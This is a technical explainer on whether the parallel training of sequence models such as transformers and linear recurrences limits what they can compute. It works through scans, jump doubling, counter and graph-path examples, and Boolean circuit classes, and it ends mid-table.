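# The tradeoff between parallel training and expressive power in sequence models

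## Sequence models, state updates and parallel training

A sequence model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that reads a list of items in order and produces an output at each position. Language models, the best-known kind, read a text and predict what comes next. Developers can train them on enormous quantities of text largely because the dominant design, the transformer, processes all positions of a text at the same time. The parallelism tradeoff is the hypothesis that this way of gaining speed limits what the model can compute. If no position has to wait for the one before it, the argument goes, the model cannot carry out certain computations in which each step depends on the value reached so far. The hypothesis concerns the architecture, meaning the fixed pattern of operations, so it would hold regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data.

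### Tokens, states and three kinds of layer

A text enters a model as a string of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary and in practice often fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the vector for token $w_i$ at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

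where the first term depends only on which token it is and the second only on where it stands. Architectures differ mainly in how they then move information from one position to another.

The older method is recurrence. A recurrent network goes through the text from left to right and keeps a state, the information it carries from one position to the next. At each position it computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

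where $h_t$ is the new state, $h_{t-1}$ the old one, and $f$ the update. In a simple version that Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, the network multiplies the old state and the input by fixed matrices, adds the results, and replaces every negative number by zero. That replacement makes the update nonlinear. Which numbers it cuts off depends on the state itself, so the network can apply one rule when a count is low and another when it is high. An update of this sort is value-dependent: the current value of the state, and not the input alone, decides which rule applies. The LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, also has a nonlinear update.

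Attention carries no state along the text. Each position instead takes a weighted average over itself and all earlier positions:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The model obtains the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ (query, key and value, with $q$ and $k$ of length $d$) by multiplying each $x$ by learned matrices. A large product $q_i \cdot k_j$ gives position $j$ a large weight in the average at position $i$. No $y$ appears on the right-hand side, so the model can compute every $y_i$ in a layer at once. A transformer stacks a fixed number of these layers and, after each layer, applies a small network to each position separately.

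Linear recurrences, the basis of newer models such as Mamba, keep a state but restrict the update. Merrill and colleagues give the general form as

$$S_t = A(x_t)\,S_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

The input determines the matrix $A$ and the added term $b$ through a formula that can be arbitrarily nonlinear. The update only multiplies the old state by $A$ and adds $b$. Substituting one step into the next gives $S_2 = A_2A_1S_0 + A_2b_1 + b_2$, so a computer can multiply $A_2$ by $A_1$ before it has any state. An update that is nonlinear in the old state doesn't allow this, at least as written.

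### Depth and work

The numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 can be added in a line or in a tree. The line computes 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 + 4 = 8, and so on up to 31. That takes seven additions, and each must wait for the one before. The tree adds neighbours first, which gives 4, 5, 14 and 8, then 9 and 22, then 31. It also takes seven additions, but four processors can finish it in three rounds. The two methods do the same total work but differ in parallel depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another, however many processors there are. Doubling the list to sixteen numbers adds eight to the depth of the line and one to the depth of the tree.

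The tree gives the correct total because addition is associative, so the terms can be grouped in any way. A sequence model needs the state at every position, not only the final total. A scan algorithm computes all the running totals in about $\log n$ rounds, using some extra additions. Linear recurrences can use a scan because matrix multiplication is also associative.

| Layer | Rounds for *n* tokens | Growth of total work |
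|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrence, run step by step | *n* | *n* |
| Linear recurrence, run with a scan | about log *n* | *n* |
| Attention | about log *n* | *n*² |

Attention takes $\log n$ parallel rounds because each position sums up to $n$ terms, which can be added in pairs along a tree. The total work grows quadratically with $n$ because each position attends to every earlier one.

These differences are large at the lengths now in use. According to Merrill and colleagues, for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a depth of $\log n$ is 16 to 20 rounds and a depth of $\log^2 n$ is 256 to 400. A step-by-step recurrence needs 64,000 to a million. Graphics processors and similar chips get their speed from thousands of fairly slow arithmetic units working in parallel, and a long chain of dependent steps leaves most of them idle. Engineers can use the idle units by training on many texts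 at once, but each text still takes $n$ steps and memory limits how many fit. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) replaced the step-by-step loop of a nonlinear recurrence with a parallel approximation method that ran up to 665 times faster.

### Training is parallel, writing is not

During training, the whole text already exists, and at each position the model predicts the next token from the true preceding ones, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) explains that this lets a transformer train on all positions in parallel, although it generates text one token at a time. Teacher forcing helps a nonlinear recurrence less. It supplies the true token at position 499, but position 500 also needs the state from position 499, which the training text doesn't contain.

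Generation differs from parallel training because the model must produce token 499 before it can produce token 500. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes generating a text of length $L$ as $L$ sequential decisions, which is true of both transformers and LSTMs. Low depth still helps with processing the prompt, but recurrent designs have an advantage during generation because their state does not grow with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer must keep 512 mebibytes in memory for a text of 32,000 tokens, while the linear recurrence in their model needs about one mebibyte.

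Engineers have found ways to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. In an example from *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the large model needs nine passes to write nine tokens on its own and fewer with five-token drafts, with no change in the distribution of its output. Other models don't write token by token. Google's experimental DiffusionGemma refines 256 tokens at once, according to Tech Times' *Google's DiffusionGemma Generates Text 4x Faster* (2026), and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) describe it in *DiffusionGemma* as up to four times faster. Mandt (2026), in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, reports speedups of 2.3 to 5.7 times from a model that emits several mutually consistent tokens per pass. These methods change how fast a model writes, but they don't settle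 what it can compute in one pass over a given text, which is what the tradeoff concerns. A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, a practice called chain of thought, does gain serial steps, one for every token it writes.

### The original claim

The name comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022). Its theorem covers only transformers and assumes log precision, meaning that every value inside the model has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is some multiple of 20 bits, which is enough to store a position or a count but far too few to store the text. The paper proves that, under this assumption, constant-depth circuits can simulate any transformer, so a transformer cannot solve any problem that such circuits cannot solve.

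Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that transformers have this limit because they were designed to be highly parallel, which training at massive scale requires. They inferred that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer "will obey limitations similar to it", so the strategy of improving language models by scaling them up may have a built-in weakness. The 2023 journal version of their paper still describes this argument as speculative.

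Part of the claim is true almost by definition, since a model that runs in a given number of rounds can compute only what that many rounds allow. Whether useful tasks need more rounds is disputable, and the answer depends largely on unproven conjectures in complexity theory. The claim also depends on how one reads "as parallelisable". An architecture might need slightly more depth than a transformer, train nearly as fast, and still escape some of the transformer's limits. Merrill and colleagues argued in 2026 that linear recurrences of the right form do this, and they now attribute the serious loss of parallelism to nonlinear recurrence.

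Merrill and Sabharwal cautioned that their negative results hold for sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may easily handle the same problem when the input is short. The results concern exact solutions, though some extend to approximate ones. They cover a single pass, so they don't apply to a model that conditions on its own earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal also said the limits might be "a blessing" if a narrower range of computable functions makes the useful ones easier to learn, but acknowledged that they had no evidence for this.

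### Express, learn, generalise

Discussions of the tradeoff easily confuse three claims that need different evidence. An architecture can *express* a task if some setting of its weights computes it. It can *learn* the task if training finds such a setting. It can *generalise to longer inputs* if the trained model stays correct on sequences longer than any in its training data. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) calls this length generalisation.

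Transformers can compute parity, but training rarely finds the weights to do it. The task is to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) show that no one-layer transformer can compute parity, whatever its weights, but that four layers are enough with ordinary attention and without the artificial assumptions of earlier constructions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) concludes that theories of expressive power do not account for what transformers learn in practice.

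*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a proof that transformers cannot learn parity on sufficiently long inputs. The proof uses the fact that flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity, whereas a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has many input strings on which no single flip changes the output, once the inputs are long enough.

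A model may also be able to learn a task but need a very large number of examples. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest training set from which a model learns to add numbers modulo $m$, testing only on lengths that occurred in training. For addition modulo 5 on sequences of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it could write out the running totals after reading the input, and about two million if it had to give each running total as it read the corresponding number. When the examples contained only the final answer, transformers failed on all but the smallest cases, while recurrent models learned the task from far less data.

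Kamber and Parhi trained a small linear recurrence that could fit the training sequences in many different ways. These solutions perform equally well at the training lengths but differently on longer inputs, and sufficiently large learning rates led to the ones that extrapolate worse. A perfect score at the training lengths is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle longer inputs.

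If no weights compute a task at all input lengths, no training procedure will produce a model that does. Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. A proof that a model cannot compute a task on long inputs does not rule out the model learning it perfectly up to length 100.

### Two counters

Two small tasks illustrate the question. A plain counter reads a string of letters and adds 1 for each "a". A reset counter does the same but returns to 0 whenever it reaches a limit, here 4. On the string *abaaabaa*, the plain counter's values are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and the reset counter's are 1, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2.

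Two processors can each take half of the string. For the plain counter, each starts from zero and obtains 1, 1, 2, 3. Adding the first half's total, 3, to every entry of the second half gives the correct counts, 4, 4, 5, 6. The plain counter is a linear recurrence with $A = 1$ and $b$ equal to 1 for an "a" and 0 otherwise, and it splits into pieces as easily as the eight numbers did.

For the reset counter, the second processor also obtains 1, 1, 2, 3, but the correct values are 0, 0, 1, 2. The reset falls in a different place because the true starting value was 3, which the second processor did not have. The counter's update is value-dependent, which seems to force the steps to run one after another. In this case, the processors can avoid that by counting as the plain counter does and taking the remainder after division by 4, which turns 4, 4, 5, 6 into 0, 0, 1, 2. This shortcut works because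 every "a" adds exactly 1 and a reset removes exactly 4. It may fail for other rules for changing a count, though some of those rules have shortcuts of their own.

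## Which counting tasks can be split into parallel pieces

The remainder shortcut for the reset counter is one case of a general method. Any run of consecutive updates maps each possible starting state to an ending state, and a processor can compute this map without the actual starting state. One processor can compute the map for the first half of a text while another computes it for the second half. Applying the first map and then the second gives the effect of the whole text.

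So far this excludes no update, because effects can be combined in any grouping, like numbers in a sum, and every run can be described correctly by the list of its updates. But that list is as long as the run, and a processor that receives it must still go through it step by step. Splitting the work saves time only if each run has a short summary that gives the final state for any starting state, and if two such summaries combine into another short one.

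### The scan

*Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) describes a simple scan for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. Each processor holds one item. It adds the value held one place to its left in the first round, two places to its left in the second, and four places to its left in the third.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
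| Items | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

Position 7 starts with 2 and adds the 9 next to it to get 11. It then adds 6, which is already the sum of items 4 and 5, and finally 8, the sum of items 1 to 3. The number of items each entry covers doubles every round, so a million items need 20 rounds. *Scan* (1996), a set of lecture notes from San Diego State University, has the same procedure and refers readers to Guy Blelloch's *Prefix Sums and Their Applications*. Papers on linear recurrences usually cite the 1990 version of Blelloch's work for scans.

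To gain speed, this scan makes 17 additions where a single processor would make 7, and the excess grows with the length of the list. Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* (1980) showed that the excess can stay small. One of their constructions first adds neighbours, which gives 4, 5, 14 and 8, and then uses the same method to find the running totals of that shorter list, which are 4, 9, 23 and 31. These are the right totals for positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. The remaining positions need at most one more addition each (4 + 4 = 8, 9 + 5 = 14, 23 + 2 = 25), so the whole calculation takes 11 additions in four rounds. Another of their circuits takes the minimum of three rounds and uses 12 additions. For 128 items the minimum is seven rounds, and their circuit needs 369 additions against 769 for the simpler scan. In general, their circuit for *n* items uses fewer than 4*n* operations in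 the minimum number of rounds.

A scan works for addition and any other operation that allows regrouping, including ones in which order matters. Hillis and Steele kept the earlier item on the left to preserve the order, and they used the procedure to multiply long chains of matrices.

### A plain count

For the plain counter, the summary of a run is the number of times "a" occurs in it, and combining two summaries means adding them. The summary takes 10 bits after a thousand letters and 20 bits after a million.

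Any run of steps in a linear recurrence can be summarized by one matrix and one vector. If the earlier of two runs multiplies the state by $A$ and adds $u$, and the later run multiplies by $B$ and adds $v$, the two together multiply by $BA$ and add $Bu + v$. *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) uses this rule to train a recurrent model with a scan. For a state of $d$ numbers, the summary has $d^2 + d$ numbers, regardless of the run's length. The matrix and vector at each step must not depend on the layer's own earlier state, because a processor starting in the middle of the text would then have to wait for that state before it could compute them.

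Combining matrices can take a lot of computation even when their size is fixed. Designers often choose matrices of a special form, such as a diagonal matrix plus a small correction, because a single step then takes very few operations. The product of many such matrices generally loses this form. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) therefore multiplies full $d \times d$ matrices in the scan, which takes about $d^3$ operations per combination, and keeps $d$ between 4 and 32 to limit the computation. At $d = 32$, a combination takes 32,768 multiplications, while applying a full matrix to a state takes 1,024.

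### Counts with a fixed set of values

The remainder shortcut worked for the reset counter because every "a" added exactly 1. It fails if some letters add 2 and the counter still returns to exactly 0 whenever it reaches 4 or more. For example, adding 2 to 3 gives 5, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, but the counter goes to 0.

The counter still has only four possible values, so a processor can try them all. It records the effect of a letter as a table of four numbers, the new values for the old values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding 1 has the table (1, 2, 3, 0), and adding 2 has the table (2, 3, 0, 0). The run +1, +2, +2, +1 has the table (1, 3, 3, 1), and the run +2, +1, +2, +2 has the table (2, 0, 0, 0). To combine the two runs, a processor looks up each entry of the first table in the second. The first table sends 0 to 1, and the second sends 1 to 0. The other three starting values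 also end at 0, so the combined table is (0, 0, 0, 0). The remainder shortcut would wrongly give 1, because the eight letters add up to 13.

This works for any finite automaton, which is a device with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The table for a run has one entry per state, however long the run is. For a count modulo $m$ the table is always a rotation, so a single number can stand for it, which is why the remainder shortcut exists at all. Ladner and Fischer gave the general procedure: turn each symbol into its table, scan the tables, and look up the starting state in each result. For an automaton with $s$ states, one way of building this as a circuit of elementary logic gates has a depth of

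$$(1 + \log_2 s)\log_2 n + \text{a constant},$$

and a total size that grows only in proportion to $n$. The factor in brackets is the cost of combining two tables.

Adding two binary numbers by hand is a task of this kind. The carry is a state with two values, and the result in each column depends on it. Two 0s in a column always produce a carry of 0, two 1s always produce a carry of 1, and a 0 with a 1 passes on the incoming carry. Any sequence of columns also has one of these three effects, so two bits can summarize it. Ladner and Fischer used this to construct a circuit of depth $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 2$, which is 14 for 64-bit numbers. Their method also produces a circuit that is essentially the carry-lookahead adder engineers had already designed by hand.

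Hillis and Steele gave a less regular example, splitting program text into words, symbols and quoted strings. Whether a space separates two words or belongs to a string depends on the quotation marks before it, so the task seems to require reading the text in order. Their automaton has nine states, and each character becomes a table of nine entries, one for each state. The parallel method does far more computation per character than reading the text in order, so it is faster only when the text is long enough.

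### A counter that cannot fall below zero

Tables of this sort don't help with a counter that has no upper limit. Consider the update

$$h_t = \max(h_{t-1} + x_t,\; 0),$$

which adds a positive or negative number and replaces any negative result by zero. A stock of goods behaves like this if customers who find the shelf empty go away. The update is value-dependent, since subtracting 3 takes 5 to 2 but takes 2 to 0. On the inputs +2, −3, +1, −1, −2, +3 the counter ends at 3, although the inputs add up to 0.

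The summary of a run turns out to need just two numbers. Every single update has the form $\max(h + a, b)$, with $a = x$ and $b = 0$. Applying one such map after another gives

$$\max(\max(h + a_1, b_1) + a_2,\; b_2) = \max(h + a_1 + a_2,\; \max(b_1 + a_2,\; b_2)),$$

which has the same form again. So $(a_1, b_1)$ followed by $(a_2, b_2)$ combines to $(a_1 + a_2, \max(b_1 + a_2, b_2))$. The first number is the plain total of the run, and the second is a lower limit: whatever the starting value, the run never ends below it.

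Two processors can now share the six inputs. The first takes +2, −3, +1. The pairs (2, 0) and (−3, 0) combine to (−1, 0), and adding (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second takes −1, −2, +3 and obtains (−3, 0) and then (0, 3). Together the halves make (0, 3), so the counter ends at max(*h* + 0, 3) for a starting value *h*. From 0 that is 3. From 5 it is 5, and indeed the counter would then pass through 7, 4, 5, 4 and 2 without ever touching the floor. A scan gives the pairs for every position:

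| Input | +2 | −3 | +1 | −1 | −2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of all inputs so far | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Counter, starting from 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A counter with a ceiling as well as a floor needs three numbers instead of two, by the same kind of calculation.

The update $\max(h + x, 0)$ is linear in a sense. If taking the larger of two numbers replaces addition, and ordinary addition replaces multiplication, the update multiplies the old state by $x$ and adds a constant. A scan needs only a few rules of arithmetic, including that multiplication distributes over addition. The replacements obey this rule. For example, adding 2 to the larger of two numbers gives the same result as adding 2 to both and then taking the larger. Merrill and colleagues set up their theory of recurrent models for any number system with these properties,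 though they prove their main results for ordinary fractions. The linear recurrences in current language models also use ordinary arithmetic, so the fact that this counter can be computed with a scan doesn't show that one of their layers can express it.

### A total that restarts at a cap

Now let the items be positive whole numbers no larger than a cap. The state is a running total that restarts at the current item whenever adding that item would take the total over the cap. Text editors fill lines in roughly this way, starting a new line with any word that does not fit. With a cap of 10 and the items 4, 5, 3, 8, 2, 6, the totals are 4, 9, 3, 8, 10, 6.

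As long as the cap stays at 10, the total has at most eleven values and a table is enough. The task is harder when the cap grows with the length of the input, because the effect of a run is much more irregular than it is for the floor counter and so harder to capture in a formula. Take the first three items, 4, 5 and 3, with a cap of 10. If the total before them is 0 or 1, it ends at 3. If it is between 2 and 6, it ends at 8, and if it is between 7 and 10, it ends at 3 again. A run of $k$ items can need $k + 1$ such cases, one for each place where the first restart might fall and one for no restart, so the summary may be as long as the run.

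Once the total has restarted at some item, nothing before that item matters. So instead of working out what happens for every possible total, a processor can work out, for each position, where the total would restart next if it restarted there.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain running total | 4 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Next restart | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | none | none |

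A scan computes the plain running total, and the last row can be computed from it. For a restart at position 2, the plain total before that position is 4, so the next restart falls where the plain total first exceeds 4 + 10 = 14, which is position 4. Because the totals only rise, a processor can find the next restart by binary search in about $\log n$ steps, and the searches for all positions can run at once.

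The first item counts as a restart, and following the jumps from it leads to the other restarts at positions 3, 4 and 6. The total never restarts at 2 or 5, even though position 2 points to 4. Following the chain one link at a time takes as many steps as there are restarts, which can be $n$. Jump doubling shortens this by having every position replace its target with its target's target in each round, so that each jump covers two links, then four, then eight. Here, after one round, the jumps lead from 1 to 4, from 2 and 3 to 6, and from the other positions off the end.

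The procedure for finding the true restarts starts by marking position 1. In the first round, the single jump from position 1 marks position 3. In the second round, the double jumps from positions 1 and 3 mark positions 4 and 6, which completes the chain. The number of marked positions can double in every round, so a chain of a million restarts takes about 20 rounds.

Hillis and Steele describe jump doubling for linked lists, where each cell of memory holds only the address of the next cell. They at first believed a computer must go through such a list serially, because it has to follow eight pointers to find the ninth cell. They found the algorithm surprising, and learned that others had discovered it several times before.

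Once the restarts are marked, the remaining computation is a linear recurrence. With $A = 0$ at marked positions, $A = 1$ elsewhere, and $b$ equal to the item, a scan produces 4, 9, 3, 8, 10, 6. An earlier stage has already determined which rule applies at each position, so the choice no longer depends on the total that this last stage computes.

Santoni builds a language model around the same arrangement. In each layer above the first, the update depends on the current token and the state of the layer below, so a processor can select the updates for all positions before the layer's own scan begins. Santoni proves that the lower layer is necessary in at least one setting. A single layer cannot output the first symbol of a string of 0s and 1s if its update depends on the token alone, its matrices never make the state vector longer, and its state can take only finitely many values. The same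 symbol would have to overwrite the state at position 1 and leave it unchanged everywhere else. One extra layer solves the task, since the layer below can distinguish the first position from the later ones.

### Following a path through a graph

In the last task, the state is the number of a node in a graph, and each input is an edge $(i, j)$, an arrow from node $i$ to node $j$. If the state equals $i$, the update sets it to $j$; otherwise the state doesn't change. For example, suppose the state starts at node 1 and the edges are (1,3), (2,4), (3,5), (4,6), read in that order. The first edge moves the state to 3 and the third moves it to 5. The second and fourth don't apply, so the path ends at node 5.

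Merrill and colleagues call this problem sorted deterministic graph connectivity. The input is a source node, a list of edges and a target node, and the answer is yes if a path leads from the source to the target. "Deterministic" means that each node has at most one outgoing edge, and "sorted" means that the edges are listed in order of the node they leave. In the example above, every edge also leads to a higher-numbered node, so a single left-to-right pass never reaches a node's outgoing edge before the path has reached that node. Node numbers are written in unary, as rows of identical symbols, so no number exceeds the length of the input and a state of about $\log n$ bits can hold any of them.

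Sorting the edges does not make the problem easier in complexity terms, because the sorted version is still complete for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory. Merrill and colleagues show this by taking an unsorted graph and making as many copies of its nodes as it has edges. An edge from $i$ to $j$ becomes an edge from $i$ in each copy to $j$ in the next. All edges now lead forward, and a path in the old graph corresponds to a path through the copies.

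This update has no short summary. A processor that starts in the middle of the text needs a summary that gives the right answer for every node at which the path might arrive. Suppose its run contains one edge out of each of the nodes 1 to $k$, and each edge leads to one of $m$ later nodes. There are $m^k$ such runs, and any two of them send at least one starting node to different places. The summary must therefore be different for each run, which takes at least $k \log_2 m$ bits. For a thousand edges with 1,024 possible targets, that is 10,000 bits, while the state is a single 11-bit number.

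Jump doubling still applies. Nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 point to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Nodes 5 and 6 have no outgoing edge, so they point to themselves. After one round of doubling, nodes 1 and 3 point to 5 and nodes 2 and 4 point to 6, so every node now points to the end of its path. A path of a million edges needs 20 rounds.

### How large the summary becomes

The floor counter, the capped total and the path through a graph all have value-dependent updates, but all three can be solved in parallel in far fewer than $n$ rounds. Value-dependence alone therefore doesn't make a task sequential. The tasks differ in how much a processor must store about a stretch of input before the state at its start is available.

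| Task | Summary of a run | Size after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | one number | 10 bits |
| Four-valued reset counter | table with an entry for each value | 8 bits |
| Floor counter, steps of ±1 | two numbers | about 21 bits |
| Total with a large cap | list of cases | up to 1,001 cases |
| Path through a graph | table with an entry for each node left | 10,000 bits, with 1,024 targets |

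The size of the summary affects the depth as well as the memory. Hillis and Steele count a message from any processor to any other as one step, so jump doubling takes about $\log n$ rounds, like the scan. But a circuit of two-input gates needs about $\log n$ layers to pick one entry out of a table of $n$ entries, and it must do this in every round, so its total depth is about $\log^2 n$.

Ladner and Fischer's formula for finite automata gives roughly the same figure. For an automaton with four states and an input of 65,536 symbols, the leading term is 3 × 16 = 48. If the number of states grows with the input and also reaches 65,536, the leading term becomes 17 × 16 = 272. The work rises much more steeply, because every table now has 65,536 entries.

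With six nodes, the path problem is a finite automaton with six states, and a scan over small tables solves it at any length. The same holds for the capped total with a cap of 10. The summaries grow without limit only when the number of nodes or the cap increases with the input, so a model's success on small graphs is little evidence about whether it can handle graphs that grow with the input.

The lower bound on the summary also does not prove that the path problem needs a depth of $\log^2 n$. It rules out only the strategy in which each processor condenses its own stretch of input into a few numbers. Another method might use all the edges at once and finish in fewer layers. According to Merrill and colleagues, whether such a method exists for any L-complete problem is a longstanding open question.

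## Circuit depth and the classes used to prove limits

Proving that no method can finish a task in fewer rounds requires a definition that covers every method, and complexity theorists use the Boolean circuit for this.

### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops that takes bits as input. Each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of its inputs, and the last gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which is parallel depth counted in elementary logical operations.

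Each circuit handles inputs of a single length, so handling all inputs takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. The number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Without this limit, depth would mean little, because a circuit with about 2ⁿ gates can store the answer to every possible input.

Fan-in is the number of wires entering a gate. If fan-in is at most two, a gate at depth *d* can depend on at most 2^*d* input bits, so an answer that depends on all of 65,536 bits needs a depth of at least 16. With unbounded fan-in, a single AND gate can take all the bits at once and adds only 1 to the depth. Real chips combine a few values at a time, so Merrill and colleagues measure parallel running time with bounded fan-in.

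A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, and a majority gate is the case where *k* is half the inputs. With threshold gates, a circuit of depth four can compute parity at any input length *n*. It has *n* threshold gates side by side, one for each *k*. Exactly *k* inputs are 1 if gate *k* outputs 1 and gate *k* + 1 outputs 0, which a NOT and an AND can detect, and an OR over all odd *k* gives the answer. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that use only AND, OR and NOT gates, with unbounded fan-in, define the class AC0. Parity provably lies outside AC0, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes.

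When each input length has its own circuit, each circuit could store an answer that no program can compute. Uniformity rules this out by requiring a simple procedure that produces the circuit for length *n* from *n* alone. In *High Precision Multiplicative-Error Approximation of #SAC^1 Functions in Logspace Uniform AC^1* (2026), the procedure is a program with about log *n* bits of working memory. Merrill and colleagues use a stricter version, in which a logical formula describes the circuits. Uniform circuits are the fair comparison for a trained model because it has the same weights at every length.

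### From constant depth to polynomial time

The limits in this field rest on a chain of classes, in which ⊆ means that each class lies inside the next and may be equal to it:

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{PNC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^2 \subseteq \mathsf{P}.$$

| Class | What may solve the problem | A complete (hardest) problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | circuits of constant depth with threshold gates | are at least half of the bits 1? |
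| NC1 | circuits of depth about log *n*, fan-in two | does a list of rearrangements leave five objects in their original order? |
| PNC1 | circuits of depth about log *n* that add, subtract and multiply whole numbers and answer yes if the result is positive | is the top-left entry of a product of 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 positive? |
| L | a program with about log *n* bits of working memory | the path problem: does a path lead from one node to another, with the edges in sorted order? |
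| NC2 | circuits of depth about log² *n*, fan-in two | not needed here |
| P | a program that runs in polynomial time | what does a given circuit output on a given input? |

TC0 lies inside NC1 because a circuit of depth about log *n* can add *n* bits and so replace a threshold gate. Stacking a constant number of these circuits keeps the depth proportional to log *n*. NC1 lies inside PNC1 because arithmetic can express AND as $xy$ and NOT as $1-x$.

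PNC1 circuits take somewhat more depth when their arithmetic is done on individual bits, because their numbers can become enormous. Squaring 3 sixteen times in succession gives a number of more than 100,000 bits, and multiplying such numbers bit by bit takes many rounds. The best known construction works with remainders instead of the full numbers and has a depth of about $\log n \cdot \log^* n$, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to bring $n$ down to about 2. For $n = 65{,}536$, the successive logarithms are 16, 4 and 2, so $\log^* n$ is 3.

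Jump doubling explains why L lies inside NC2. A program with $c \log n$ bits of memory has only $n^c$ possible memory contents. Combined with the program's position in the input, these give a polynomial number of configurations, each of which leads to exactly one next configuration. The program's run is therefore a path through a graph, and doubling finds the end of that path in depth about $\log^2 n$.

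NC2 lies inside P because one processor can evaluate a polynomial number of gates one after another. P also contains the circuit value problem, the last entry in the table. *Local Homophily on Bicolored Graphs is P-complete* (2026) defines this problem as deciding whether a given circuit evaluates to true on a given input. The circuit's depth can equal its number of gates, and nobody has found a general way to evaluate such circuits in far fewer rounds than their depth.

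For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate the factor $\log^* n$ at about 3. That gives PNC1 a depth of roughly 48 to 60, compared with 16 to 20 for log *n* and 256 to 400 for log² *n*. They treat log depth as the boundary of efficient parallel computation and consider PNC1 nearly within it.

### How completeness works

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a simple translation turns every other problem in the class into it. The translation has to be weaker than the class. For L, a translation that could use log *n* bits of memory could solve any problem in the class and pass on only the answer. Merrill and colleagues use first-order reductions, which AC0 circuits can carry out.

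The word problem for the group $S_5$, which involves permutations of five objects, is a simple case of state tracking. It is in NC1 because a circuit can represent each permutation as a table of five entries and combine the tables, as for any finite automaton, in depth about log *n*.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that computing the result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is hard for the circuit class NC¹. His proof uses rearrangements to compute AND. Given conditions *x* and *y* and rearrangements *a* and *b*, the steps are to perform *a* if *x* holds, perform *b* if *y* holds, undo *a* if *x* holds, and undo *b* if *y* holds. If either condition fails, the steps cancel and the objects return to their original order. If both hold, the objects end up in a different order, provided that the order in which *a* and *b* are performed affects the result. The final order therefore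 shows whether *x* AND *y* is true.

With five objects, one can choose *a* and *b* so that the outcome is again a rearrangement of the kind the construction needs, which allows nesting to any depth. Each level makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a list of at most $n^2$ rearrangements. With four objects, the rearrangements always cancel by the third level of nesting.

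### Proving a limit

Suppose TC0 circuits can simulate every model of some architecture, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved for transformers with log precision. If one of these models solved the $S_5$ problem at all lengths, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1 by translating each input into a list of rearrangements and simulating the model on that list. TC0 and NC1 would then be the same class, so if the two classes differ, no such model exists.

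A similar argument shows that an architecture is hard to parallelise. If a recurrence can solve an L-complete problem, shallow circuits that simulate it would give shallow circuits for every problem in L. Merrill and colleagues apply this argument to nonlinear recurrences.

Placing an architecture in a circuit class gives only an upper bound on what it can compute. An architecture in TC0 may be unable to solve some TC0 problems, just as the one-layer transformer cannot solve parity.

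### Where the counting tasks fall

| Task | Lowest class known to contain it | What is known about its hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | TC0 | complete for TC0 |
| Reset counter with a fixed limit | TC0 | outside AC0 |
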